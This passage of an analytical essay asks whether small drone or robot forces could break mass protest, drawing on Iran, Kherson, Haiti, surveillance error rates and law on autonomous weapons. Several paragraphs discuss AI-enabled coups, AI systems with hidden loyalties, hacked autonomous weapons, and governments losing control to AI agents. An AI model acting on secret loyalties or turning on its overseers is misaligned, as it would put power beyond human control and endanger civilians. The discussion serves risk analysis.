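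The January crowds had not returned to Iran's streets by October 2026. It is hard to tell whether the massacre deterred people, because the war gave Iranians other reasons to stay home. Air strikes had killed about 1,300 people by mid-March, and anyone who protested during a foreign attack risked looking like a supporter of the enemy. The government could also treat dissent as treason. Amnesty International (2026) counts more than 6,000 arbitrary arrests after the war began, including those of protesters, journalists and lawyers.

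The war could also have made an uprising more likely, since it killed the Supreme Leader and damaged an economy whose problems had already brought people into the streets. If Iranians stayed at home even then, the January killings may have frightened them deeply, or they may have hated the bombing more than they hated the government. Because the war could have either encouraged or discouraged protest, it isn't clear whether the killings deterred people more or less than they appear to have.

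Repression in Iran continued after at least one step towards peace, a framework agreement with the United States. Radio Svoboda's *«Змусити мовчати, придушити, стратити»* (roughly, "Silence, suppress, execute") reports that Iranians spoke of growing fear after the agreement, and of persecution for contact with foreign media. This makes it less likely that the arrests were only a wartime measure.

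Even without a war, nine months would have been a short test of whether the killings deterred protest. Security forces killed 72 people in the protests of 2009, between 300 and 1,500 in those of 2019, and more than 500 in those that began in 2022. Each time the protests ended, but after the last two, another nationwide wave began only about three years later. January 2026 was far bloodier. Al-Monitor's *Amnesty says Iran committed 'crimes against humanity' in crackdown on 2022 protests* (2026) quotes Amnesty as calling it "even deadlier and more staggering" in scale. The deterrent may therefore last longer, but a new wave by October 2026 would be unlikely even if it lasts no longer than before.

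The government does not seem to be relying on the January killings to deter further protest. Noon Post, citing sources inside Iran, reported that officials were worried about what people would do once the air strikes stopped and they faced a ruined economy. Officials kept the Basij on the streets and lowered the recruitment age. The war itself created a need for men, so these measures do not clearly prove that the government feared its own people. They do show that it was looking for more enforcers after the massacre.

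The killings have not ended strikes either. During a US naval blockade, Iran International reported in a headline that a truckers' strike had spread to more cities on its fifth day, according to the truckers' union.

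## Predictions of machine enforcers and armed drones used on civilians, 2014 to 2026

Even after killing thousands of people, Iran's government was looking for more men. Several writers have predicted that machines will one day do the work of soldiers and police, freeing rulers from this need. Most of these predictions give little support to the small-force claim, because they concern loyalty or cost and include little about how large a force would be needed.

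Russia's army has used armed drones against people in towns and cities in southern Ukraine since 2024, and Haiti's government has used them in its own capital since 2025. People fly these drones by remote control, so neither country has an automated force. But the two campaigns show what armed machines can achieve when their operators are out of the crowd's reach.

### Cheap armies and the end of people power

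In 2014 the business news site Quartz published *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, an essay by the economist Noah Smith. Smith argued that the gun had given ordinary people power for centuries. A farmer could learn to use one in two weeks, so winning wars came to depend on motivating large numbers of people rather than on the loyalty of a few highly trained noblemen. Even Stalin and Mao, he argued, had to win popular support. Smith thought ordinary people would lose this power when autonomous drones became cheaper than infantry "at any scale", and that the few people who owned the drones could then do what they liked to everyone else.

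This claim is about price and ownership. Smith imagined swarms of drones and robot armies, and nothing in the essay suggests that a few machines could control a large population.

The essay also gives guns a larger role in popular power than they have had in many uprisings. Civilians' rifles played no part in the fall of East Germany's government in 1989, and very little in Sheikh Hasina's fall in Bangladesh in 2024. Robot armies would threaten such movements mainly by replacing soldiers who might refuse to shoot.

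Smith's answer to strikes was that the rich might one day get everything they need from robots. He compared this to countries whose governments live on natural resources instead of their people's work, citing Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran. Iran complicates the comparison, because its oil workers helped bring down the Shah by going on strike. A government that lives on oil can manage without most people's labour, but it still needs the workers who extract it.

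### Few people or few machines

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has separately argued, in articles and in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), that weapons able to find and attack people without supervision are potential weapons of mass destruction. An army needs a million soldiers to use a million rifles, but a few people can launch as many of these weapons as they can afford. The number of people willing to kill then no longer limits the number of victims.

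A "small" automated force can mean one with few people or one with few machines. Ten people commanding 10,000 armed machines would be a small force only in the first sense. Russell argues that the number of people can be tiny, but he assumes a very large number of machines.

If an automated force needs only a few people to break mass protest, a ruler no longer needs much support among those who carry weapons. If it also needed only a few machines, it would be cheap and quick to assemble, and many more governments could have one.

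Russell's argument also covers only killing. In Andijan and in Iran, enforcers kept questioning and arresting people for months after the shooting stopped, and a weapon that needs no supervision does neither.

### Ruling without consent

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments depend on the people they rule for taxes, administration and security. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police and army, and this restrains it in two ways. It cannot do too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers come from, and the soldiers can refuse orders, individually or as an institution. Replacing soldiers and police with machines would weaken both restraints.

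Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make security forces far more powerful, partly through surveillance, so that a government might predict unrest and stop it before it could put pressure on anyone. They do not claim that a small force would be enough. If unrest were stopped that early, there might be very little shooting, because protesters would never gather. This resembles Zhukov's argument that governments with better information need less violence.

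Their argument doesn't require a cruel ruler either. Competition with other states and the appeal of cheaper administration could push an ordinary government towards automation, and the politicians nominally in charge might lose influence along with everyone else. Their evidence is largely comparisons, including one with oil states that resembles Smith's. No country has automated its police and army, so the argument remains a forecast.

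*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group could seize power using AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. It identifies three risks: an AI workforce could be loyal to a single person, AI systems could have secret loyalties that are very hard to detect, and a few people could gain sole access to the most powerful systems.

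Of all these predictions, Forethought's comes closest to the small-force claim. Forethought suggests that controlling a fraction of a country's military forces might be enough, since coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other units from intervening. But plotters mainly have to overcome the rest of the state, by taking a few important places and convincing other commanders that they have won. Myanmar's generals seized power easily in 2021 but then lost control of much of the country.

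Forethought claims that a new ruler might defeat strikes and civil disobedience by replacing workers with AI, and might even replace loyal supporters. This would prevent both strikes and splits among the people around the ruler, which armed machines alone would not. To break the strikes of 1978 this way, the Shah would have needed, besides weapons, machines that could run oilfields, banks and government offices. The armed force might be small, but only if an enormous machine workforce supported it.

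Secret loyalties would also undermine the assumption that machines cannot defect. A system that appears to serve the ruler might really serve an official, a foreign government or the head of the company that built it. Hackers might also take over an army's existing autonomous weapons.

Soldiers often defect piecemeal. In Beijing, the 28th Army disintegrated at Muxidi while other armies continued their operations. Machines running the same software could all be turned against a ruler at once, so a ruler who buys them to avoid relying on disloyal soldiers has to trust the people who made them.

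Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent anyone from controlling enough of it to stage a coup. Deng may have been taking a similar precaution in 1989 when he used army units from all over China.

### Kherson

Russian troops captured the Ukrainian city of Kherson in 2022 and withdrew across the Dnipro River that November. Since July 2024, Russian soldiers on the far bank have used small drones to attack civilians in the city and nearby towns. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine's *They are hunting us* (2025) draws on interviews with 91 people and more than 300 videos, many filmed by the drones. The videos show drones attacking people who were walking, cycling, driving or waiting for a bus.

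Ukrainian prosecutors counted 146 civilians killed and 1,405 injured in two districts between June 2024 and 10 March 2025, about one death every two days. The *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2025) says that by October 2025 local authorities put the toll at over 200 dead and over 2,000 injured, along 300 kilometres of the river and in three regions. All these counts are Ukrainian, because Russia does not recognise the Commission and has not answered its letters. The Commission also tried to investigate Russian allegations of Ukrainian drone attacks on civilians, but could not reach a conclusion without access to the area.

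These attacks are a small part of the war's harm to civilians. Pieder (2026) reports in *At least 15,000 civilian casualties documented in Ukraine in 2026* that all weapons together killed or injured an average of more than 400 civilians a week across Ukraine in the first eight months of 2026.

Thousands of people left the area because of the drones, and local authorities said that some places had almost entirely emptied. Those who stayed were mainly older people, people who could not move easily, and people looking after relatives or property. Artillery was hitting some of the same towns, so drones cannot explain every departure. But residents who had decided to stay told the Commission that a drone attack on their house finally made them leave.

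Egypt's security forces killed about four times as many people in one day at Rabaa as the drones killed along the Dnipro in more than a year. The drones had such a large effect relative to the number of people they killed because residents were in danger whenever they went outdoors. Over thirty days in the summer of 2024, the regional governor counted about 3,300 drone attacks, which killed seven people and injured 112. Some of the attacks may have been aimed at soldiers, but residents could not know that when they heard a drone coming. Most of them were alone or in groups of two or three when a drone appeared, so they did not have the protection of a crowd.

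Attacks on ambulances, fire engines and repair crews made every other danger worse. One injured man, covered in blood, walked for about two hours to a place where an ambulance could collect him.

Human pilots flew the drones and watched their victims through a camera. The Commission identified individual pilots, their units and their commanders, all under one headquarters, the "Dnepr" Group of Forces led by Colonel-General Mikhail Teplinsky. The number of pilots who took part is unknown. Even if they were few, they relied on a much larger army that held the far bank, much as the gunners who shelled Chechen villages relied on the Russian garrison around them.

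Distance seems to have given human drone pilots much of the obedience that people expect from machines. In May 1989 Beijing's residents could climb onto a truck and talk to the soldiers, but nobody in Kherson could talk to a pilot across the river. Some of the pilots, or people close to them, posted videos of the attacks online with mocking captions. They were fighting a war against another country, so this doesn't show whether they would attack civilians in their own home town.

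### Emptying streets and ending a movement

The Commission concluded that the drone attacks were part of a policy to drive civilians out, and that they amounted to murder and forcible transfer as crimes against humanity. Russian social media channels repeatedly told residents to leave, and the attacks did drive civilians out.

A ruler facing protest usually wants people to stay where they are, go to work, pay their taxes and obey. In the towns along the Dnipro, most shops and pharmacies closed, and buses stopped running in the most dangerous areas. If a government used drones this way in its own capital, the effect would be much like a general strike.

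People in Kherson could also move to other parts of Ukraine, where the government was on their side. A ruler's own citizens may have no such refuge, though they can hide, try to cross a border or join an armed group, as thousands of young people did in Myanmar.

Emptying the streets did not give Russia control of them either. By October 2025, the front along the river had hardly moved for almost three years. Russia claims the whole region as its territory, but it could not collect taxes or arrest anyone on a river bank it did not hold.

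A defender of the small-force claim could reply that a ruler may need empty streets for only a few days. Protests in Tanzania and Iran collapsed within about a week, and machines that made people afraid to go outside might have the same effect with fewer men on patrol. Kherson is evidence that drones can frighten people into staying indoors, though the tear-gas drones in Gaza cleared people away only for minutes. But people have to go out again for food and wages, and a government that wants them back at work must then tell workers from protesters, or arrest the organisers while the streets are empty.

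### Haiti

Armed gangs control much of Haiti's capital, Port-au-Prince. In 2025 the government set up a task force outside the normal oversight of the police to attack them with explosive drones. Global Issues' *Haiti ramps up the fight against gangs in the capital* (2026) describes it as a mix of Haitian police officers and members of a foreign private military company. IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* identifies the company as Vectus Global, owned by former US Navy SEAL Erik Prince, and reports that it sent nearly 200 people to Haiti on a one-year contract. Amnesty International's *Haiti* calls on the authorities to clarify who operates the drones and under what legal framework.

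HaitiLibre's *Kamikaze drones are not sparing the population* (2026) reports that Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 people killed in 141 drone operations in Haiti between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026. That is almost nine deaths per operation, and the deadliest strike killed 57 people. CounterVortex's *New international 'Gang Suppression Force' for Haiti* summarises a UN report that gives a toll of 3,497 deaths in all security operations over almost the same period. If the two counts are comparable, drones caused about a third of these deaths.

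Haiti is therefore a useful test of what a few people with armed machines can do, although the contractors never worked alone. BINUH, the UN's political office in the country, reported that by the end of 2025 the gangs could no longer expand in the capital, and credited police operations, a foreign force and local self-defence groups (*Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti*, 2026). But the government had not fully regained control of the gangs' neighbourhoods.

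BINUH's *Haiti* (2026) and Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026) give figures for two later quarters:

| | Oct–Dec 2025 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed, by anyone | 1,523 | 1,408 | 1,167 |
| Share of deaths and injuries in security operations | 62% | over 40% | over half |
| People kidnapped for ransom | 156 | 81 | 137 |
| People outside the gangs killed or injured from the air | 32 | 9 | 14 |

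Deaths fell, perhaps partly because of the operations. Kidnappings dropped to 57 in the first quarter of 2026 but then rose again. Gang members gradually returned to Bel Air and La Saline, two neighbourhoods the security forces had driven them out of. Gangs also attacked places they had largely left alone, and two attacks on the town of Kenscoff killed at least 105 people.

The government and its allies evidently did not think drones were enough. The UN Security Council authorised a planned 5,500-person foreign Gang Suppression Force, which was still not fully in place by November 2026. The head of BINUH called for a stronger state presence in areas the security forces had recently retaken.

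The gangs' treatment of suspected informers helps explain why drones could not do this. In the last three months of 2025, gangs in the Croix-des-Bouquets district killed 24 people because they were suspected of helping the police or had videos of police operations on their phones. Drones can kill a gang leader but can't protect the neighbour who said where to find him, which fits Kalyvas's argument about informers.

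Haiti's gangs are a poor stand-in for a protest movement. Unarmed protesters would be easier to suppress in one way, because they lack the gangs' guns and income and could not retake a neighbourhood from the police as the gangs have. But many residents hate the gangs, and some took up arms against them, so Haiti's government probably had more local help than a ruler shooting protesters could expect.

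### Telling a protester from a bystander

The Haitian drone campaign may be less selective than it first appears. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes Human Rights Watch's breakdown of the dead, which includes at least 43 adults who were reportedly not gang members, and 17 children, together about 1 in 21 of those killed by drones. That share depends on who classifies the dead as gang members, which is hard to check in a neighbourhood the gang controls. Across all security operations, people with no gang links were about 12 percent of the dead and injured between April and June 2026, and more than 16 percent in the next three months.

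In August 2026 at least 32 boys aged 14 to 16 whom a gang had forced to join died in fighting with the security forces in Gressier, near the capital. A machine that could recognise gang members perfectly would still have picked out these boys, because identifying someone as a member does not show whether he joined by choice.

Protesters are probably harder for a machine to identify than gunmen, because there is often little visible difference between a protester and a bystander. A nurse walking home through a demonstration looks much like someone who came to join it. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a machine can tell the two apart. People also find this difficult, or make little effort to do it, as the shooting of medics and journalists at the Gaza fence showed.

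Governments already use machines to recognise particular faces. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems used for surveillance or for choosing suspects, including British police vans with live facial recognition, a Chinese policing platform called IJOP, and Sfera in Russia. Sfera scans faces in the Moscow metro, and police have used it to stop people on their way to protests, though officers still make the arrests.

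These systems can only be as selective as the lists they work from. Sania and colleagues warn that predictive policing relies on vague thresholds of suspicion that can cover peaceful protesters or entire ethnic and religious minorities. They also find that human checks often fail because users do not follow the rules.

One of the six is Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. In 2024 the magazine +972 reported that officers often spent about twenty seconds on each name, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The Israeli army said Lavender was only a database that helped analysts.

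An error rate of one in ten can do far more damage than it seems to. Let *p* be the share of people who are protesters, *s* the share of protesters a system correctly flags, and *f* the share of everyone else it flags by mistake. The share of flagged people who really are protesters is

*ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

Suppose the system flags 90 percent of protesters and 10 percent of other people. The table applies these rates to an invented city of a million people, 10,000 of them protesters, and to a square during a demonstration.

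| | Whole city | Square during a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| People present | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Protesters | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Protesters flagged | 9,000 | 8,100 |
| Others flagged by mistake | 99,000 | 100 |
| Share of flagged people who are protesters | 8% | 99% |

Almost everyone the system flags in the square is a protester, but nine out of ten people there are protesters anyway, so the system adds little. In the city, it wrongly flags about eleven people for each one it flags correctly. Even if the false alarm rate fell from 10 percent to 1 percent, slightly more than half of the people flagged there would still be innocent.

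A government can do better by adding phone records, informers and officers who know the neighbourhood, but each of these requires more surveillance or more people. A government using machines is therefore more likely to need such help to find protesters who have gone home than to shoot into a crowd.

### Whether cheap weapons will be indiscriminate

There is an economic reason to expect cheap armed machines not to be selective. A machine that has to tell people apart needs better equipment and more testing than one that attacks anybody in a given area. A buyer who does not mind killing bystanders can skip both and spend the money on more machines. If this is right, the forces that poor or desperate rulers can afford will also be the least selective.

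The cost difference may shrink, because software is cheap to copy once developed. Machines also lack some causes of careless killing, such as the fear and rage of the soldiers in Beijing, and a drone operator across a river has time to look before attacking.

The Commission found that drone pilots in Kherson could clearly see that their victims were civilians and attacked them anyway. A message on one of the Russian channels warned that in the marked zone "any movement is a target". The violence was indiscriminate even though each attack was precise, because the pilots attacked anyone in the zone. Better cameras would not have made the violence selective, since the pilots were not trying to spare anyone.

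Precise attacks of this kind would have the same drawback for a ruler as random shelling, because people are not safe even if they stay at home. One woman told the Commission that she could not hang out her washing, because a pilot who saw it would know that someone lived there.

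## How large a machine force the evidence implies

The number of people killed, and therefore the number of shooters, explains only part of how people respond. Russian drone pilots emptied much of the river bank around Kherson while killing, on average, about one person every two days. The fear caused by so few deaths suggests that a small force might be enough to break mass protest, but other governments have killed far more people and then faced bigger crowds.

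### Average risk and what people expect

Dividing the number of people killed by the number present gives a low risk of death even for notorious massacres. If 1,000 civilians died in Beijing in June 1989, which is within the usual range of estimates, that was 1 in 1,000 of the million people who had filled the centre at the movement's height, or 1 in 100 of the 100,000 or so in the square. As many as 1,400 people died in Bangladesh in 2024. If a million people marched there, which is only a guess, about 1 in 700 died.

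The averages are similar, but the protests in Beijing ended and those in Bangladesh drove Sheikh Hasina from power. This is partly because most of the deaths in Beijing came in one night, while those in Bangladesh came over several weeks. About ninety people died on 4 August 2024, the day before Hasina fled, or roughly 1 in 11,000 in a crowd of a million.

People's expectations also matter. Someone deciding whether to march tomorrow has to guess how many people will come and what the government will do. The risk as that person sees it is

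expected risk = *q* × *K*/*N*,

where *q* is the chance that the government will open fire, *K* is the number of people it would kill, and *N* is the size of the crowd. All three are guesses. The Beijing residents who blocked the army in May probably thought *q* was close to zero. After the night of 3 June they had every reason to think it was close to one.

Guesses about *N* can change even more. Suppose a woman is sure the government will shoot and expects it to kill 100 people. If she thinks 100,000 others will march, her risk is 1 in 1,000. If a massacre convinces her that only 1,000 will dare, her risk is 1 in 10. Her expected risk has risen a hundredfold, although the government has added no shooters. If everyone thinks as she does, few people come, and those who do face the high risk they feared. The same arithmetic can help protesters, because anyone who believed the whole country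 would march on Dhaka had reason to feel safer joining.

The size of the force affects this calculation mainly through *K*, and expectations can easily outweigh that effect, which is the best argument for the small-force claim. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who thinks the threat of automated violence could keep tyrants in power if they used it "only sparingly to demonstrate its potency". People can hope that soldiers will refuse to shoot, but if they faced obedient machines, their only hope would be that nobody gave the order.

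There is little evidence that using the machines sparingly would be enough. The fear around Kherson came from frequent attacks, even though few of them killed anyone. Iran's government killed thousands of people in two nights and still sent out patrols, banned gatherings and made tens of thousands of arrests. A massacre can convince people that a ruler is willing to kill, but they must also believe that he could soon reach them where they live.

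### Five tasks in a crackdown

A lasting crackdown involves at least five tasks, which require very different numbers of people. The same men often did several of these tasks. In Beijing, for example, soldiers cleared the roads and then patrolled the city, so adding up the rows of this table does not give the total number of people.

| Task | People needed in past cases | What machines could do | What would still need people |
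|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing one place | fewest: fifty riflemen at Amritsar, with about a thousand troops in the city | most of it | giving the order, negotiating |
| Holding it | more, and around the clock: patrols and checkpoints in Beijing and Andijan | watching, threatening people who return | deciding whom to let through |
| Acting in many towns at once | very many: protests in about 200 towns and cities in Iran | travelling, shooting | local command, repairs |
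| Finding and detaining people | many, for months: over 42,000 arrests in Iran by 28 January 2026 | searching records, matching faces | informers, arrests, guards |
| Keeping offices and the economy running | most: a large part of the workforce | little, unless AI can do the strikers' jobs | nearly all other work |

Clearing a place is the task a small machine force could most plausibly take over, but even this can depend on negotiating with protesters. Several thousand students left Tiananmen Square after an officer agreed to let them go. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons could not communicate or mediate in this way. AI systems can now hold a conversation, which weakens that objection, but protesters would still need a reason to believe a machine's promise of safe passage.

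Holding a place takes more people because it has to be guarded day and night. Human guards work in shifts, so a single roadblock takes several times as many people as are standing at it. Machines would greatly reduce the number of people needed. But they would have to let workers such as nurses and bakers through, or the government would shut down its own city.

The size of the force a ruler needs depends most on how many places people protest in at the same time, and much less on the total number of protesters. Fast machines can deal with towns one after another. The aeroplanes sent to Gujranwala in 1919 arrived hours before the troops did. But the same machines cannot be in every town that rises on the same evening. If protest spreads to ten times as many towns, the ruler needs roughly ten times the force, which would cancel the advantage of machines that each did the work of ten soldiers.

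Arrests take a lot of work. The monitoring group HRANA's counts imply roughly 1,800 a day in Iran between 6 and 28 January. Each time, somebody had to go to a door, take the person away, and guard and question them. Machines could find names faster, but more names mean more arrests to make. A government can avoid some of this work by punishing people without arresting them, such as by cutting off their phones or dismissing them from their jobs, and machines could do much of that with little human labor.

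Killing suspects at home would be a poor substitute for arresting them, though a defender of the small-force claim might argue that armed machines make arrests unnecessary. The dead can't be questioned about their friends, and most of them would probably be the wrong people, since even a fairly accurate system would flag far more bystanders than protesters across a whole city. The killings would therefore look random to the neighbours.

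The last task involves the most people because it includes the strikers. Armed machines could guard a refinery, as soldiers did for the Shah, but they could not run it.

A machine force could therefore scatter a much larger crowd once. To end a national movement, it would have to be large enough to occupy all the necessary places for as long as needed, though a few people could still command it. These conclusions rest on an analogy with human forces, because no government has yet tried to put down mass protest with an automated one.

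### Three positions on scale

Three positions fit at least some of this evidence:

- A small force is enough, because machines don't refuse orders and people will soon learn to fear them.
- A small force can clear a square but cannot end a movement.
- Size matters less than whether the people around the ruler stay united and whether the government knows who its opponents are.

Writers can predict loyal machine armies without believing that a small one would be enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a hypothetical dictator who builds a police force of drones and robots that follows orders with total loyalty and suppresses uprisings. That prediction is about obedience, and the force could still be enormous.

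The second position fits Amritsar, where the shooting emptied the Jallianwala Bagh but the national movement grew. It also fits Kyiv, where about two dozen riot policemen could not keep Viktor Yanukovych in power. Months of arrests followed the shooting in Andijan, so it is not a clear exception.

The seven cases between 2005 and 2025 support the third position, because the army's loyalty best separated the rulers who survived from those who fell. The position also fits ordinary life under dictatorship, which involves little shooting. In their review of research on authoritarian rule, Sania and colleagues report that rulers often manipulate information because it takes fewer resources than open repression, and use harassment and threats to stop opposition from spreading. But these methods may depend on a large force that people rarely see, since a threatening phone call from the police is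 frightening because of what the police can do next.

Even a united and loyal army can have too few men for all the places it has to hold. Myanmar's generals stayed together after 2021 and kept the capital, but they lost much of the country to people who had taken up arms.

### Strikes and scattered protest

Strikes are hard to reconcile with the claim that a small force is enough, because it can't fire on a crowd if people stay at home, and replacing them with AI would take a vast machine workforce. But a ruler may be able to survive a strike without ending it. Myanmar's generals stayed united and outlasted the strikes of 2021. The Shah fell after the strikes of 1978, and his generals then declared themselves neutral. This fits the view that unity among the people around the ruler matters more than the size of his force, because a strike is most dangerous when they start to blame him for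 it. The strikes also harmed the two governments to different degrees, so unity may not be the whole explanation.

Scattered protest also strains a small force, because the force can't attack every crowd. Consider a hypothetical force that can be in five places at once and kills 50 people in each before the crowd disperses. If 100,000 protesters gather in one square, 50 people die, each protester's risk is 1 in 2,000, and the protest is over for the day. If the same people gather in 100 towns, with 1,000 in each, the force can attack five crowds and kill 250 people. The average risk rises to 1 in 400, and to 1 in 20 in the five towns attacked, but the protests continue in the other 95.

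Spreading out therefore makes protest more dangerous on average, because a small crowd offers less protection, but it also leaves most of the country outside the government's control. The small force can win only if people in the other 95 towns go home for fear of being next. LeBas and Young's surveys in Zimbabwe give some reason to doubt that they would, since images of violence on social media had little effect on people's willingness to protest. However, a massacre in the next town might frighten people much more.

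A small force could be waiting if the government could predict which town would rise next. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make such predictions more feasible. They are difficult because people's willingness to protest depends on how many others they expect to join, and they may not know how many to expect until the day.

### People who could still refuse

Kulveit and colleagues point out that a security force can stand aside and let others overthrow the government, as the Shah's army eventually did. A machine force would leave fewer people able to do this, but commanders, operators, technicians and suppliers would still have some power to refuse.

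A ruler can choose a small group of operators much more carefully than the soldiers of a large army. He can pay them well and keep them as far from the crowd as the pilots across the river from Kherson were from their victims.

Each person in a small group also matters more. By one count, the soldiers who ran away in Beijing in 1989 were less than one percent of the force, and the rest continued. Suppose instead that a machine force depends on twenty specialists, and each has a 1 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is

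1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

Whether a refusal stops the force depends on how easily the ruler can replace the person who refuses. Xu Qinxian commanded an army and refused to lead it into Beijing, but it went without him. Specialists may be harder to replace than generals. They can also resist without openly disobeying, as one Chinese commander did when he pretended his radio was broken. A technician could make a similar excuse about a machine, and the ruler might not know enough to check it.

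If machines eventually maintain and command themselves, these people will matter less, but the ruler will have to trust the machines completely. Forethought describes the risks of secret loyalties and hacking, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also warns of political subversion and of instructions inserted by insiders. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilian governments might lose control of AI systems, connects this with an old problem for rulers, who need armed forces but fear them. AI gives the state more capacity but makes the ruler dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them.

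In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal theorist Veitch (2025) argues that authoritarian states are as vulnerable as democracies to losing power to autonomous AI systems. He reasons from how such systems escape legal control, not from any case in which a dictator lost power to one. His argument is still a useful warning against assuming that machines without sympathy for protesters would be loyal to the ruler.

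A ruler who doubted his machines could use several separate forces so that no single one could turn on him, as Deng Xiaoping probably did with his armies. That would make the total force larger, so he may not dare to rely on a force small enough to be cheap. Some rulers would take the risk anyway, especially if they feared their own soldiers more than the machines' suppliers.

Given these objections, the second position is the strongest account of what a small force can do, but unity and information explain more about which rulers survive. The claim that a small force is enough is most defensible if "small" refers to the number of people in command, who may control a very large number of machines.

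### Limits on numbers and limits on kind

If a small force is enough, limiting the number of armed machines a government may own protects people very little, because almost any limit would allow a force that size. A limit would not help much more if a large force is necessary, because governments buy weapons mainly for war, and an army equipped to fight another army already has far more than it would need to attack unarmed people in its own capital. Deng used field armies in Beijing rather than building a special force. Limits on numbers could still make a build-up easier to notice, but most of the protection would have to come from other measures.

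Rules about what machines may do, and who may order them to do it, are useful however large a force would need to be. In an August 2026 working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and allowing the rest to attack only objects that are military by nature. A government that obeyed this rule in wartime would have no autonomous weapons built for attacking people, so it would have none to use against a crowd at home.

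The proposal does not cover weapons with a human pilot, such as the drones at Kherson, so it would not protect protesters from them. A government might also be able to convert a machine that attacks vehicles into one that attacks people, though the proposal would make the conversion illegal and give engineers and suppliers a clear reason to refuse to help.

### The rules for policing a crowd

International standards forbid nearly all the shootings described so far. Under the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), police may fire at people only in narrow circumstances, mainly to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when milder means are not enough. They may kill intentionally only when it is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life. They may not use firearms just to disperse a crowd, even a violent one. Political instability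 and public emergencies do not justify exceptions, and the same rules apply to soldiers doing police work.

The Basic Principles also forbid governments to punish an official who refuses an order to use force that would break the rules, a protection Xu Qinxian did not have. Officials who kill on a plainly unlawful order cannot use the order as a defence if they could reasonably have refused it. Commanders are responsible if they knew or should have known about unlawful force and did not do everything in their power to stop it.

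Many of these rules work by giving the person holding the gun a reason to refuse, and an automated force has no such person. The rules on commanders still apply, but Human Rights Watch warns that it would be hard to convict an operator for the unpredictable actions of a machine that the operator could not understand. An officer who switched on the machines might be able to claim that they had malfunctioned, a defence that a ruler who ordered a massacre could not easily use.

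In 2020 the Human Rights Committee, a body of United Nations experts, issued General Comment 37, which interprets the right of peaceful assembly in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It states that governments must never police an assembly with fully autonomous weapons that can use lethal force against participants without meaningful human intervention. At a drafting session, one committee member, Gentian Zyberi, was unsure which existing weapons belonged in this category. Another, Vasilka Sancin, wanted to replace "should never" with the firmer "shall never", and the final text uses "must never".

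General Comment 37 treats remotely controlled weapons more leniently than autonomous ones. The committee warns that they may raise tensions, tells governments to use them "only with great caution", and holds governments fully responsible for the results. A ruler could therefore avoid the ban on autonomous weapons by keeping a human pilot, although the ordinary rules on lethal force would still make a massacre unlawful. He might also claim that a person approved every attack. Israeli officers reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each name that the Lavender system marked, and governments could dispute whether such a short review is meaningful intervention.

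The committee also states that soldiers should not normally police assemblies, and that officials must record every use of force and report it promptly. Machines could make recording and reporting easier because they can keep detailed logs. At Kherson, investigators used videos filmed by the drones as evidence. But Russian channels had published many of those videos, and a government that wanted to hide a massacre would keep its logs secret.

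These rules have not stopped a determined ruler. Iran is a party to the covenant and killed thousands of protesters in January 2026. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. The rules may have more influence on people a ruler needs but doesn't fully control, such as foreign suppliers, engineers and officers who may one day face a court.

### War, policing and the Geneva talks

Governments have mostly discussed autonomous weapons under the law of war, which lets a soldier kill an enemy soldier who poses no immediate danger. The law on policing doesn't let an officer do that to a protester, so a machine that is lawful on a battlefield could be unlawful at a protest.

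Since 2014 most of the talks have taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. A 2001 amendment extended it to civil wars but expressly excluded riots and similar disturbances, although a new protocol could have a wider scope. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that covers policing as well as war and requires meaningful human control over any use of force.

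A ruler could try to exploit the gap by calling protesters terrorists or claiming that the country is at war. Uzbekistan and Iran described many of the people they killed in similar terms. General Comment 37 says that even during an armed conflict, the rules of policing still govern force at a peaceful assembly, and civilians there keep their protection unless they take a direct part in the fighting. But the comment interprets a human rights treaty, and governments negotiating under the weapons convention do not have to copy it.

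In November 2026 the convention's members met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028* (2026) reports that 163 countries had voted on 29 October for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting treaty negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban, counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

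But the convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing law of war was enough. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026), at about two in the morning on 21 November delegates were considering a promise to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, but other reports agree on the outcome.

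The members gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it could also be viewed less favorably. The experts could still produce a binding protocol, though the United States and Russia can still block one.

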